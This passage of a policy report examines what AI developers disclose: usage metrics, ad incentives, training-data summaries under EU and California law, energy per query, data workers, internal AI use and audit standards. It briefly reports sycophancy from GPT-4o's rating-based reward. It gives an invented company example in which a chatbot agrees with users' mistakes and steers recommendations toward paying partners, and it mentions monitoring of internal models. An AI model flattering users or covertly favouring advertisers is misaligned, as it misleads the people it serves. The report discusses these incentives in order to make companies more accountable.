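The choice of denominator matters even more for Grok. Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*, put Grok's paying users at about 1.9 million. That is 1.6% of the people who use Grok's features each month, but only 0.3% of X's monthly users.

User retention is the share of people who start using a product in a given month and still use it some months later. Without this figure, readers can't tell from a rising user count whether many people try the product and then abandon it. A chatbot that gains 60 million users in a quarter and loses 50 million has the same net growth as one that gains 10 million and loses none.

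Time spent with a chatbot is hard to interpret. A long session may mean that the chatbot is helping with a difficult problem, that its answers are bad and the user has to keep asking, or that the user is lonely. An agent that works for an hour while its user is at lunch takes almost none of the user's time. Companies should therefore report time in conversation separately from time that agents spend working alone.

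Companies should also publish more than the average time users spend with a product. If 90 of 100 users spend five minutes a day with a chatbot and ten spend three hours, the average is 22.5 minutes, which is typical of neither group. The median is five minutes, and the 95th percentile, which a reader worried about dependence needs, is three hours.

In early 2026, OpenAI claimed that time spent on ChatGPT was four times that of the next largest AI app and four times that of all other AI apps combined. Both claims can be true only if the second-largest app accounted for nearly all the time spent on ChatGPT's rivals. A figure in minutes would have been easier to check.

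### Ads, referrals and purchases

ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in $1 billion in annualized revenue at the end of August, only about 2% of OpenAI's total and less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. But that revenue had grown tenfold in a few months. OpenAI reported that in most campaigns, advertisers either pay per click or use bidding that aims for a particular outcome, such as a sale. So OpenAI has a financial interest in what users do after reading an answer, as well as in whether they see an ad.

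OpenAI says that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong", but it gives no values for these measures. A more direct test of advertising's influence would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions with ads on and off, and report how often its answers recommend an advertiser's products in each case.

Beyond ad load, the useful figures are the share of ads that users click, the value of purchases that start in the chatbot, and any commission the developer earns on them. Publishers also want to know whether chatbots still send them readers through unpaid links. Google told investors that AI features in its search engine send "billions of clicks to websites every week". Without the number of AI answers, nobody can calculate how often they lead to a click, or whether that rate is falling.

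### The monetization narrative

Readers could have a full set of numbers and still not know what the company is trying to achieve. To address this, Strauss, O'Reilly and the economist Mariana Mazzucato proposed a "monetization narrative", a written account of how a company turns users' data, attention and activity into revenue. It would appear in the description of the business at the start of the annual 10-K. The idea comes from their work on large internet platforms at University College London. That work included a 2021 paper, listed among the Social Science Research Council's *Working Papers*, on how 10-K rules help those companies conceal market power.

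Their reasoning starts from search engines and social networks. These services are free, so a company can't raise the price, but it can put more ads above the search results or fill a feed with whatever keeps people scrolling. Users get a worse product, while the accounts show only higher revenue. Strauss and colleagues describe how social media began as a way to keep up with friends and, under pressure to make money, shifted to holding users' attention. They see AI companions and endless feeds of generated video heading the same way. The AI Disclosures Project's *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets* argues that without operating metrics, outsiders will notice such a change only when it is too late.

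The comparison fits some AI businesses better than others. A company that sells ads earns more when people stay longer. One that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing behind every extra question, so it has a reason to limit heavy use. A company that bills by the token, as Anthropic mostly does, earns more from longer answers and from agents that take more steps than they need. The narrative would be most useful for showing which incentive dominates and whether that is changing.

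The 2025 wishlist's version for Anthropic has three parts. The first is what the company rewards in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training that shape how a model responds. Investors should know if training encourages longer conversations, or if commercial considerations affect how strict the safety filters are. The second is how the company earns money from the businesses around its model, including whether the model favors certain partners when it picks a tool or a source. The third is indirect value, such as conversations that help train the next model.

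A narrative for an imaginary chatbot company, Larkspur, might read:

> Larkspur earns 70% of its revenue from subscriptions, 22% from advertising and 8% from commissions on purchases. Free users saw an average of 2.1 ads per hour this year, up from 1.4, which produced about half of our growth in advertising revenue. In fine-tuning, we reward answers that human raters judge correct and useful, and since March we have also rewarded answers after which free users return within a week. The new reward lengthened the average session by 6% but made the model more likely to agree with users' mistakes, so we reduced it in August. When two products suit a request equally well, the chatbot recommends the one that earns us a commission. We train later models on free users' conversations unless they opt out, as 12% have.

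Larkspur's lawyers could easily empty it:

> Larkspur earns revenue from subscriptions, advertising and commerce partnerships. We show ads in ways that respect the user experience. We train our models to be helpful and to earn long-term trust. We regularly review quality and engagement signals and make changes where appropriate. Our recommendations reflect many factors, including relevance. We may use data to improve our services, in line with our privacy policy.

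Every sentence in the second version is true, but any competitor could publish it unchanged. It leaves out the ad load, the reward for return visits, that reward's side effect and the preference for paying retailers. Disclosures this vague are a realistic worry. Strauss and colleagues cite a study of annual reports in which Netflix, Motorola and Salesforce discussed AI risks only in superficial, boilerplate terms.

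A rule could make empty disclosures harder to write by requiring companies to report revenue by source, ad load for this year and last year, each commercial measure used in training, and any change that raised revenue while making the product worse by the company's own measures. Editors could also delete any sentence that would be equally true of a competitor.

### What companies publish by choice

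OpenAI and Anthropic have both published large studies of how people use their chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Automated classifiers sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher had to read them. By the end of the period, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9%, but that is about 340 million of the 18 billion messages sent each week.

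The sample left out business accounts, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations, and users who gave their age as under 18. These exclusions were defensible for privacy, but they mean the study can't be used to answer questions about teenagers, the users regulators worry about most. It also didn't connect topics to revenue.

Anthropic's first study of this kind, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), matched more than four million Claude conversations to a US government list of job tasks. In 57% of the conversations, people worked with Claude on a task, and in 43% they handed it over. The study reports shares but doesn't give Claude's total number of users or conversations. If coding's share falls in a later study, readers can't tell whether people are using Claude less for coding or more for other tasks.

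Both studies are careful and more informative than a press release. For comparison, Google announced that 63% of Gemini users speak to it and that 38% of school requests come with an attachment. But OpenAI and Anthropic can stop publishing such studies whenever the results become awkward.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. Services with at least 45 million users face stricter rules. ChatGPT comes under the Act because it can search the web, so OpenAI counts only people who use that feature. Search Engine Land reported that this count rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold. By September 2025 it was 120.4 million.

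On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", based on a declared 159.1 million users, and gave OpenAI four months to comply (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). As of early December, the designation is in force, but the additional duties do not yet apply.

OpenAI's latest count of ChatGPT search users in the EU, published in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. OpenAI warns readers not to rely on the figure for purposes other than the DSA. That is reasonable, because search users are only some of the people who use ChatGPT in the EU, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Commission also publishes companies' own figures without endorsing their methods, according to PPC Land's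 *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

The new duties should produce better information than the count does. OpenAI will have to assess risks to minors, elections and users' wellbeing, undergo independent audits every year, and give approved researchers access to data. It must also publish a searchable collection of its ads that shows who paid for each one, how they targeted it and how many people it reached. The collection won't reveal ad load, because it leaves out answers that appear without ads.

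The Commission hasn't settled how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary conversation without a web search might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. Companies that ignore the rules risk fines. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over failings in X's collection of ads.

### The US inquiry into companion chatbots

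The most detailed official list of product metrics comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic was not among them. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

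The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks for monthly figures on each product, broken down by age group. They include:

- logged-in users, logged-out users and subscribers
- daily and monthly active users
- the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of sessions per day, minutes per session, and minutes per day and month
- revenue and profit, with revenue split by source

The FTC also asked how each company makes money from its chatbot, including any link the company has found between revenue and engagement. It requested plans for making conversations longer or more frequent, and an account of how the company trained and fine-tuned its models. These requests come close to requiring a monetization narrative, supported by internal documents.

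The order defines a user as a human in the United States who visits through an app or browser. This definition excludes bots and is better than most companies' own. However, the order never defines "active", so the seven companies could still have sent counts that aren't comparable.

The public may see little of this, because the FTC must combine or anonymize confidential business information before publishing it. The order is still a useful template, since it shows that an agency can ask for these figures in a few pages.

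### Are training goals trade secrets?

Companies can fairly object to disclosing their fine-tuning data, the weight given to each reward and the software that scores answers, because these took money to develop and a competitor could copy them. But a competitor would learn little from a general goal such as rewarding return visits, which every consumer internet company tracks. The wishlist tries to avoid the problem by suggesting that Europe could require only non-proprietary information that companies already track. But a company could call almost any goal proprietary, so a rule would have to name the items companies must disclose publicly and require them to give the rest to a regulator in confidence, as the FTC did.

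The claim that training goals are too technical to explain is weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Investors can understand this explanation, and it gave competitors nothing they could use to build a better model.

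Such statements are harder to check, but an auditor could make progress with two narrower questions. The first is whether any training reward used engagement, return visits, clicks or purchases, or a model trained to predict them. The second is whether any of these measures helped decide which version the company released. The second question matters because a company can keep engagement out of training and still release the version people use most.

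Honest answers to both questions could still miss changes in how a model behaves. OpenAI's extra reward in the GPT-4o case was based on ratings rather than time spent, and it produced flattery because people tend to rate flattery highly. Developers should therefore report changes in behavior as well as their goals, for example by publishing how often a model agrees with false statements before and after each major update.

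## Training data, energy and labour

To build a model, a developer needs writing and pictures that other people made, electricity from a shared grid, and workers who write and grade examples. Its accounts show what it paid for these, but not what it took without paying or the costs that other people bear, such as higher electricity bills near a data center. Developers eventually have to pay for some of this themselves, as Anthropic did for books it downloaded in 2021 and 2022.

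### How pirated books became a $1.5 billion debt

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement from the authors' lawyers. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* puts this at roughly $3,000 per book, which implies about 500,000 books. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* said that books cost about $20 on average and that Anthropic should have bought them. At that price, 500,000 books would have cost about $10 million.

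The debt came from how Anthropic obtained the books. In June 2025 the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception to US copyright, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. A statement that Anthropic trained its models on books would therefore not have helped investors assess the risk unless it included where the copies came from.

They would also have needed to know early. US accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable and can be estimated, and to describe it in the notes if it is reasonably possible. A company can therefore leave a risky data practice unreported for years if nobody sues. Anthropic's eventual settlement was almost four times its 2024 revenue but only about 9% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so rapid growth made a dangerous liability manageable.

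The total doesn't show when the company pays. AllMind cites a court report that Anthropic made a first payment of $450 million on 19 August 2026. The second is due on 25 September 2027, or 30 days after a "qualifying funding event" if that comes sooner. If the November share offering counts as such an event, the second payment is due in December 2026. The wishlist includes disclosing payment dates like these in filings, along with any insurance that covers part of the cost.

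Other cases are still open. Reddit has sued Anthropic over users' posts, and music publishers have sued it twice. The publishers' first suit covered around 500 works, and they expect the second to be among the largest US copyright cases outside class actions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) notes that Anthropic defends its data practices as fair use in the prospectus while warning of copyright liability.

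A developer should report how many works are at issue in each large case, if it knows, because the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to this exposure. US law lets courts award between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the highest sums for deliberate infringement. That comes to between $375,000 and $75 million for 500 works, and between $375 million and $75 billion for 500,000 books, which helps explain why Anthropic settled.

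### The EU's public summary of training content

A developer can measure much of its data use from its own records. It has to count tokens to plan a training run, its crawlers (programs that collect web pages) keep logs, and its accounts show what it paid for licenses. The law requires it to publish only a little of this information.

The EU's AI Act makes every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU publish a summary of what it trained the model on. The form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers all stages of training and requires more detail for some sources than for others:

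| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, behavior and dates, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content |
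| User data | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |

The Commission asks for little information about licensed data because the rightsholders already know what they sold. The summary therefore does not show how much a developer spent on licenses or what share of its data it paid for.

The developer reports the total amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing these broad ranges over the exact figures the group had proposed. The top band no longer distinguishes large models from small ones. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same band as SmolLM3,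 an open model that is probably a tiny fraction of their size.

Yes-or-no answers can hide large changes too. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary users' chats only if they opted in. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that the company then began using chats unless people turned the setting off. If a chatbot has a million users, and 5% opt in under the old policy and 20% opt out under the new one, the number whose chats the company can use rises from 50,000 to 800,000. The company would answer "yes" on the EU form under both policies. The share of active accounts that allow training would be much more informative, and the company can look it up.

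The threshold for naming public datasets leaves another gap. Developers have to name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind. A collection of 500,000 books, at perhaps 100,000 tokens each, contains about 50 billion tokens. If the developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the collection would be 0.5% of the total, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it. The form also treats anything that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free as "publicly available", whatever its copyright status, so a pirate library could fall into the same category as a government archive.

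### What developers have published

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models. They had little reason to hurry, because the Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office checks whether a company has filled in the form properly, but not whether a particular work was in the data.

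In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). They graded five documents about other models against 242 questions. Apertus, a Swiss public project, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, although it was unclear whether Microsoft meant it as the official summary. Microsoft answered the form's question about public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

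Enforcement led developers to publish more documents. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported average grades of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab, where two of the three researchers work, had to search for many of the summaries. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page, and had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the edition, so nobody could check which pages they used.

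These grades are fairly harsh because Blankvoort and colleagues scored optional fields as mandatory in their January framework, so a company that did exactly what the law requires would lose marks. But the lab also found that no developer had provided the mandatory list of websites it crawls. Without that list, a publisher can't tell whether to ask for payment or block the crawler.

### What regulators can ask to see

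Regulators can get better figures through the *Model Documentation Form*, which belongs to the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers. A company that signs the relevant chapter fills in the form and keeps it up to date. It gives some items to businesses that build on its model, and the rest to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask for specific items with a legal reason. For a model trained on 34 trillion tokens, each reader would see a different number:

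| Reader | Figure |
|---|---|
| The public | More than 10 trillion |
| A national authority | About 30 trillion |
| The AI Office | 34 trillion |

The form also covers how the company obtained the rights to other people's data, which would have been the right question to ask about Anthropic's books. It includes what the company designed the model to optimize for, so European regulators can already request part of what the monetization narrative would give investors. The public doesn't see the answers and, under the code's confidentiality rules, may never learn whether anyone requested them.

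### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's training data law, AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*), has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites under twelve headings. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a general range), whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it and first used it. Systems that serve only security or aircraft operation are exempt, as are military systems available only to the federal government.

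*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) traces how the legislature weakened the bill. After companies objected that it would expose trade secrets, lawmakers changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", and they added no means of enforcement. The companies' disclosures vary widely. OpenAI posted a short document that names broad categories, such as public data and data from partners. Google posted one brief statement for products ranging from Gemini to YouTube, though it admits that its data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail, while xAI sued to block the law.

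The law's choice of items is also odd. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* objects that developers must report when they first used a dataset but not whether it contained information about biological weapons or how they filtered it.

Shen and colleagues mainly criticise lawmakers for promising to help people protect their rights, then requiring information too general for anyone to act on. This criticism applies to both the EU and California. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book needs to search its data or have someone search it for her, but neither law provides for this. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer such questions about particular websites when rightsholders ask.

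Testing the finished model also won't settle whether a text was used in training, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it. It can also produce a passage word for word without having seen it in training, by combining fragments from elsewhere. Even a search of the training data for exact matches would miss paraphrases and translations. An auditor with access to purchase records and crawler logs is therefore probably a better check than any test of the model.

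A developer could publish useful figures such as the share of its training tokens from each kind of source, its yearly spending on licenses, and the share of users who allow training on their data. None of these would reveal which datasets gave its models an advantage.

### Energy and water per query

Energy ought to be easier to report than data, since somebody pays for every kilowatt-hour. The difficulty is deciding which kilowatt-hours belong to a query. Several companies published figures in the summer of 2025, and they are hard to compare:

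| | Energy | Water | Carbon dioxide | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | 0.03 g | Median text prompt to Gemini, including data center overheads |
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh | About 0.3 ml | Not given | "Average" ChatGPT query, with no method |
| Mistral | Not given | 45 ml | 1.14 g | A 400-token answer, on a life-cycle count that extends beyond the data center |

Google's figures come from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Mistral's from *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), and OpenAI's from a sentence in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay by Sam Altman. Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, but the two are not directly comparable. Google counted only water used at its data centers, and power stations can use far more than that to generate the electricity.

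Google also showed how much a single company's energy figure depends on what it counts. Its estimate for the median prompt would have been 0.10 Wh if it had counted only the AI chips while they were working. The larger figure also includes the other processors, machines kept idle in case demand rises, and cooling.

Suppose a chatbot answers 3 billion queries a day, or about 1.1 trillion a year, and each uses the same energy as Google's median prompt:

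| What is counted | Per query | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at work | 0.10 Wh | 110 GWh |
| The whole data center | 0.24 Wh | 263 GWh |
| Output from power stations, if the grid loses 5% | 0.25 Wh | 277 GWh |

A quarter of a watt-hour would run a microwave oven for about a second. The data center uses roughly as much energy in a year as 25,000 American homes.

Even this total could be far too low, because multiplying the median by the number of queries can miss the effect of a few very large ones. If 1% of the queries were long tasks for AI agents that used 50 Wh each, the median would stay at 0.24 Wh, but the mean would rise to 0.74 Wh and the yearly total to about 808 GWh. Google's figure also excludes images and video, because it covers only text prompts. A company should publish its total electricity use, taken from meters or suppliers' bills, and treat the figure per query as an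 extra.

Companies should report the energy used for training separately from the energy used to answer queries. If the imaginary company used 60 GWh to train its model, the chatbot would use as much in less than three months of answering queries. Yet the EU's documentation form has a box for training energy, in megawatt-hours, but none for water or for the energy a model uses once it is on sale. The form also lets developers choose their own method, so energy figures can differ for the same reasons as training costs. Shen and colleagues note that an outsider can estimate the energy used in a final training run from the amount of training data, but can't do so for versions the developer never released.

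### Average and marginal emissions

Companies must also choose how to convert electricity use into emissions. The average rate divides a grid's total emissions by its total output. The marginal rate covers only the power stations that produce more when demand rises, and these often burn gas or coal. Many companies use a third method, which gives them credit for clean power they have bought under contract. Google's figure of 0.03 g includes this credit.

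For the 263 GWh chatbot, with plausible but invented rates, the three methods would give:

| Method | Emissions per kWh | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| With credit for clean power contracts | 100 g | 26,000 tonnes |
| Grid average | 350 g | 92,000 tonnes |
| Marginal | 600 g | 158,000 tonnes |

The grid average suits a reader who wants to know the company's share of today's emissions. A state official deciding whether to approve a new data center should care more about the marginal rate, because it estimates how much the center would change emissions. The contract method mainly shows what the company has paid for. It is most persuasive when the contracts led to new wind or solar farms nearby, and much less so when the company bought certificates from old ones. Counting only the chips' energy and crediting the contracts would give about 11,000 tonnes, a fourteenth of the marginal figure in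 the table, though each figure would be correct for the method used.

A company should report both how much water its data centers withdraw and how much of it evaporates, since a data center can return most of the water it takes in. It should report these figures for each site, because a million liters matters more in Arizona than in Ireland.

### Who has to report for data centers

The EU requires owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing power to send yearly figures to a central database, including figures on electricity, water, renewable energy and reused heat. The public can see totals for each country and for the EU, but not figures for individual sites.

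In the United States, disclosure rules for large developers are piecemeal. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 but stopped defending it in court a year later. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use. However, a 2023 California climate law requires yearly emissions reports from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, including private ones such as OpenAI. The reports must cover emissions from their own operations and the electricity they buy starting in 2026, and emissions from their suppliers starting in 2027.

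All these rules work better for companies that own data centers than for those that rent them. Anthropic gets most of its computing from other companies, so the electricity it uses appears first in the reports of Amazon, Google or SpaceX. The EU's form lets a developer write "N/A" for training energy if its supplier won't provide the information, as long as the developer explains what is missing. Anthropic and its main competitors buy enough computing that they could make energy data a condition of their contracts.

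### Staff and data workers

US rules require a listed company to disclose its number of employees. For an AI developer, this number can be misleading because it leaves out people who work on its models for contractors. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, for example, is nearly $13 million per employee when those workers are not counted.

Those contractors include data workers, who label images, write model answers and grade the results. A developer can easily report how many hours of this work it bought, in which countries and at what price. But that price may be very different from what the workers earn. In 2021 OpenAI paid a contractor, Sama, $12.50 an hour for Kenyan workers to label descriptions of violence and abuse. Perrigo (2023), in TIME, reported that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's invoices would have shown only the $12.50, so a useful disclosure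 has to include what the contractor pays its workers.

Disclosure rules barely cover data labour. In the EU's public summary, developers need only give a general description, under "other sources", of data that people labelled on their behalf. Shen and colleagues list data workers' pay among the facts that nobody can verify by examining a model, and they expect workers or vendors to challenge false claims. An auditor could do better by comparing contractors' payrolls with their invoices and interviewing a sample of workers without their managers present.

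### Work that AI does inside the company

AI systems now also do some of the work of a developer's own staff. OpenAI published unusually specific figures on this in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

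The 46% is the agents' success rate on the tasks they were given, not the share of research that AI does. Suppose OpenAI's researchers have 400 tasks of this length and give 100 to agents, which finish 46. The agents have done 11.5% of the tasks. If the researchers later give agents 300 of the 400, including harder ones, and the agents finish 40% of those, the success rate falls but the agents' share of the tasks rises to 30%. A company should report how many tasks it gave to agents and how many it didn't.

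The spending figure should be reported alongside what the usage costs the company. At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to $576,000 per researcher over 240 working days a year, but OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. If its costs were about 15% of revenue, as Anthropic's were for serving customers in the first half of 2026, each researcher's usage would cost it around $360 a day. However, if a company is short of computing capacity, it gives up sales when its staff use that capacity, so the list price is closer to the true cost.

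Shareholders have a direct interest in these numbers. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is using AI to build better AI, and the company warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its competitors if the plan fails. Investors can't judge progress on that plan from revenue or headcount.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out what a fuller report would contain. They cover any model that does work shaping the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This matters because staff often use the same models that the company sells. Their list has four parts:

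- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, their scores on tests of AI research skills, and the share of the company's internal computing for running models that goes to them, averaged over a month.
- **Use:** which tasks the models do, whether they run for seconds or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
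- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses it forbids, who has access, and what it does when a model behaves badly.

The proposal is mainly about safety, but investors could also use the first two parts to see how far the company has automated its research. The figure for human review would need a definition of "review", since an expert might spend an hour on one change or approve fifty in a minute.

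Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish an overview and give regulators or outside evaluators a more detailed confidential report, every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly. They recognize that publishing the share of computing could reveal a company's strategy or push competitors to automate faster, and leave it off their list of four priorities, which does include human review of training changes. California's SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risks from internal use, so the proposal partly overlaps with existing requirements.

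They also admit that outsiders would struggle to check such a report. There is some precedent for giving outsiders access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment in 2026 after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

### Reporting job losses

The largest effects on workers are likely to occur at companies that use AI, so developers will find them hard to report. Two US approaches make employers responsible for reporting them instead.

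A Senate bill introduced in November 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Department of Labor every quarter. They would state how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results.

Since March 2025, New York employers filing the state's required notice of a mass layoff have had to indicate whether automation was a reason. In early counts, none had ticked the box. Automation probably played a part in some of those layoffs, but employers have little to gain by admitting it.

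The deeper problem is that job losses are hard to attribute to AI. If a company's sales fall by 10% in the same year that it introduces a chatbot, and it lays off 100 support staff, nobody can say exactly how many jobs the chatbot replaced. Managers might blame AI to impress investors, or blame sales to avoid angering their staff. Many jobs also disappear without a layoff, when people leave and the company doesn't replace them. The bill's question about unfilled vacancies would count some of these losses, which New York's form leaves out entirely.

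Simple counts would be harder to distort. An employer could report staff numbers, hires and departures by occupation each quarter, along with the date it introduced AI for each kind of work. Researchers could then compare it with similar employers that hadn't introduced AI. Developers could add figures on which occupations' tasks customers give to their models, as Anthropic's usage studies already do in part.

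## Setting common standards and auditing against them

AI companies count their own tokens, users and megawatt-hours, and outsiders usually can't repeat the count. An auditor can, but only after learning what the count is supposed to include. Suppose a company reports 500 million weekly users, and an auditor finds that 60 million of them opened the app without sending a message. The figure is correct if the company counts everyone who opens the app, but too high if it defines a user as someone who sends a message. If the company has no definition, the auditor can't determine whether the figure is correct.

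Professional rules therefore require a definition before an auditor can accept the work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Under its *AT Section 101*, auditors may take on a job only if suitable criteria, or rules for measuring the subject, exist and are available to readers. The criteria must be unbiased, relevant, reasonably complete, and precise enough that competent people using them would get similar results. If the criteria are too vague for a full check, the auditor may not offer a lighter one instead.

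Criteria don't have to be the same for every company. The PCAOB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by whether it resolves every complaint and another by repeat purchases within three months. An auditor could approve both figures using each company's own written definition, but readers couldn't compare them without a common standard.

### What accounting history suggests

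Before the stock market crash of 1929, companies that sold shares could present their finances more or less as they liked. In O'Reilly's account, the American Institute of Accountants, a private body, then identified the best existing practices and proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles". The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made companies that sold shares to the public register and report their finances in a standard format. The SEC largely left the accounting rules, which the acts did not spell out, to the profession. Several organizations worked on them for about four decades, until a nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), took over in 1973. Banks and private investors also began asking for accounts in the same form, which spread the standard well beyond the companies the law covered.

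AI is similar in some ways. Developers already measure their operations for their own use, and a law could require regular reports while leaving the definitions to specialists. Because only a handful of companies are frontier developers, they could agree faster than thousands of companies did.

But accountants started with centuries of shared practice and a common unit, money. AI developers have neither, and the size of a token can change whenever a company replaces its tokenizer. Unlike a buyer, someone who uses a free chatbot also has no invoice to keep as a record. A standard that took 40 years to settle would be useless for products that change every few months. Even O'Reilly thought it was too early to write AI standards when the AI Disclosures Project began.

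By August 2025 the AI Disclosures Project had made little progress on a common language and had turned to companies' internal records: logs, which record each event; traces, which follow a request through the system; and metrics, which add up the results. The project's *Year One* set out a plan to study how governments could base confidential outside audits on these records.

Such records are good evidence, but auditors still need definitions. A log can show that an employee's request used 3,000 tokens, but not whether the company should count them in its published total.

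### Who could write the standard

Developers know their own data best, but if they wrote the standard alone, they would probably choose definitions that made them all look good. The SEC could write one, as it did for oil and gas producers, but the standard would apply only to companies that file with the SEC. FASB has the most experience setting standards, but its rules cover financial statements, not operating metrics. Partnership on AI's draft lets each company choose its own definitions, so an auditor could not rely on the draft alone.

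The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), as the 1930s institute is now called, has an unusual advantage because US attestation rules automatically treat criteria as suitable if they come from a body it designates. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company that combines an examination of a business's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. The service doesn't cover business metrics.

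The rules also normally accept criteria from a group of experts that publishes its proposals for comment. A small independent board of developers, investors, customers and auditors, with developers in the minority, seems the best choice. It could begin with three figures, such as token volume, active users and computing capacity in use, and proceed as follows:

1. Each developer publishes its current definition.
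2. The board drafts a common one and invites comments.
3. Developers apply the draft to a past quarter's logs and report any problems.
4. The board adopts the definition, and the SEC can later endorse it.

The third step is particularly useful because it shows whether companies can produce the figure before anyone has to rely on it. Developers don't need to wait for the board to finish, because an auditor can already check a developer's figures against the developer's own definitions.

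### How the audit works

The audit starts with the criteria. For token volume, a company might define the total as "all tokens our models processed for people outside the company between 1 July and 30 September, counting each request once." The company must take responsibility for the total in writing. The auditor can't both produce the number and give an opinion on it.

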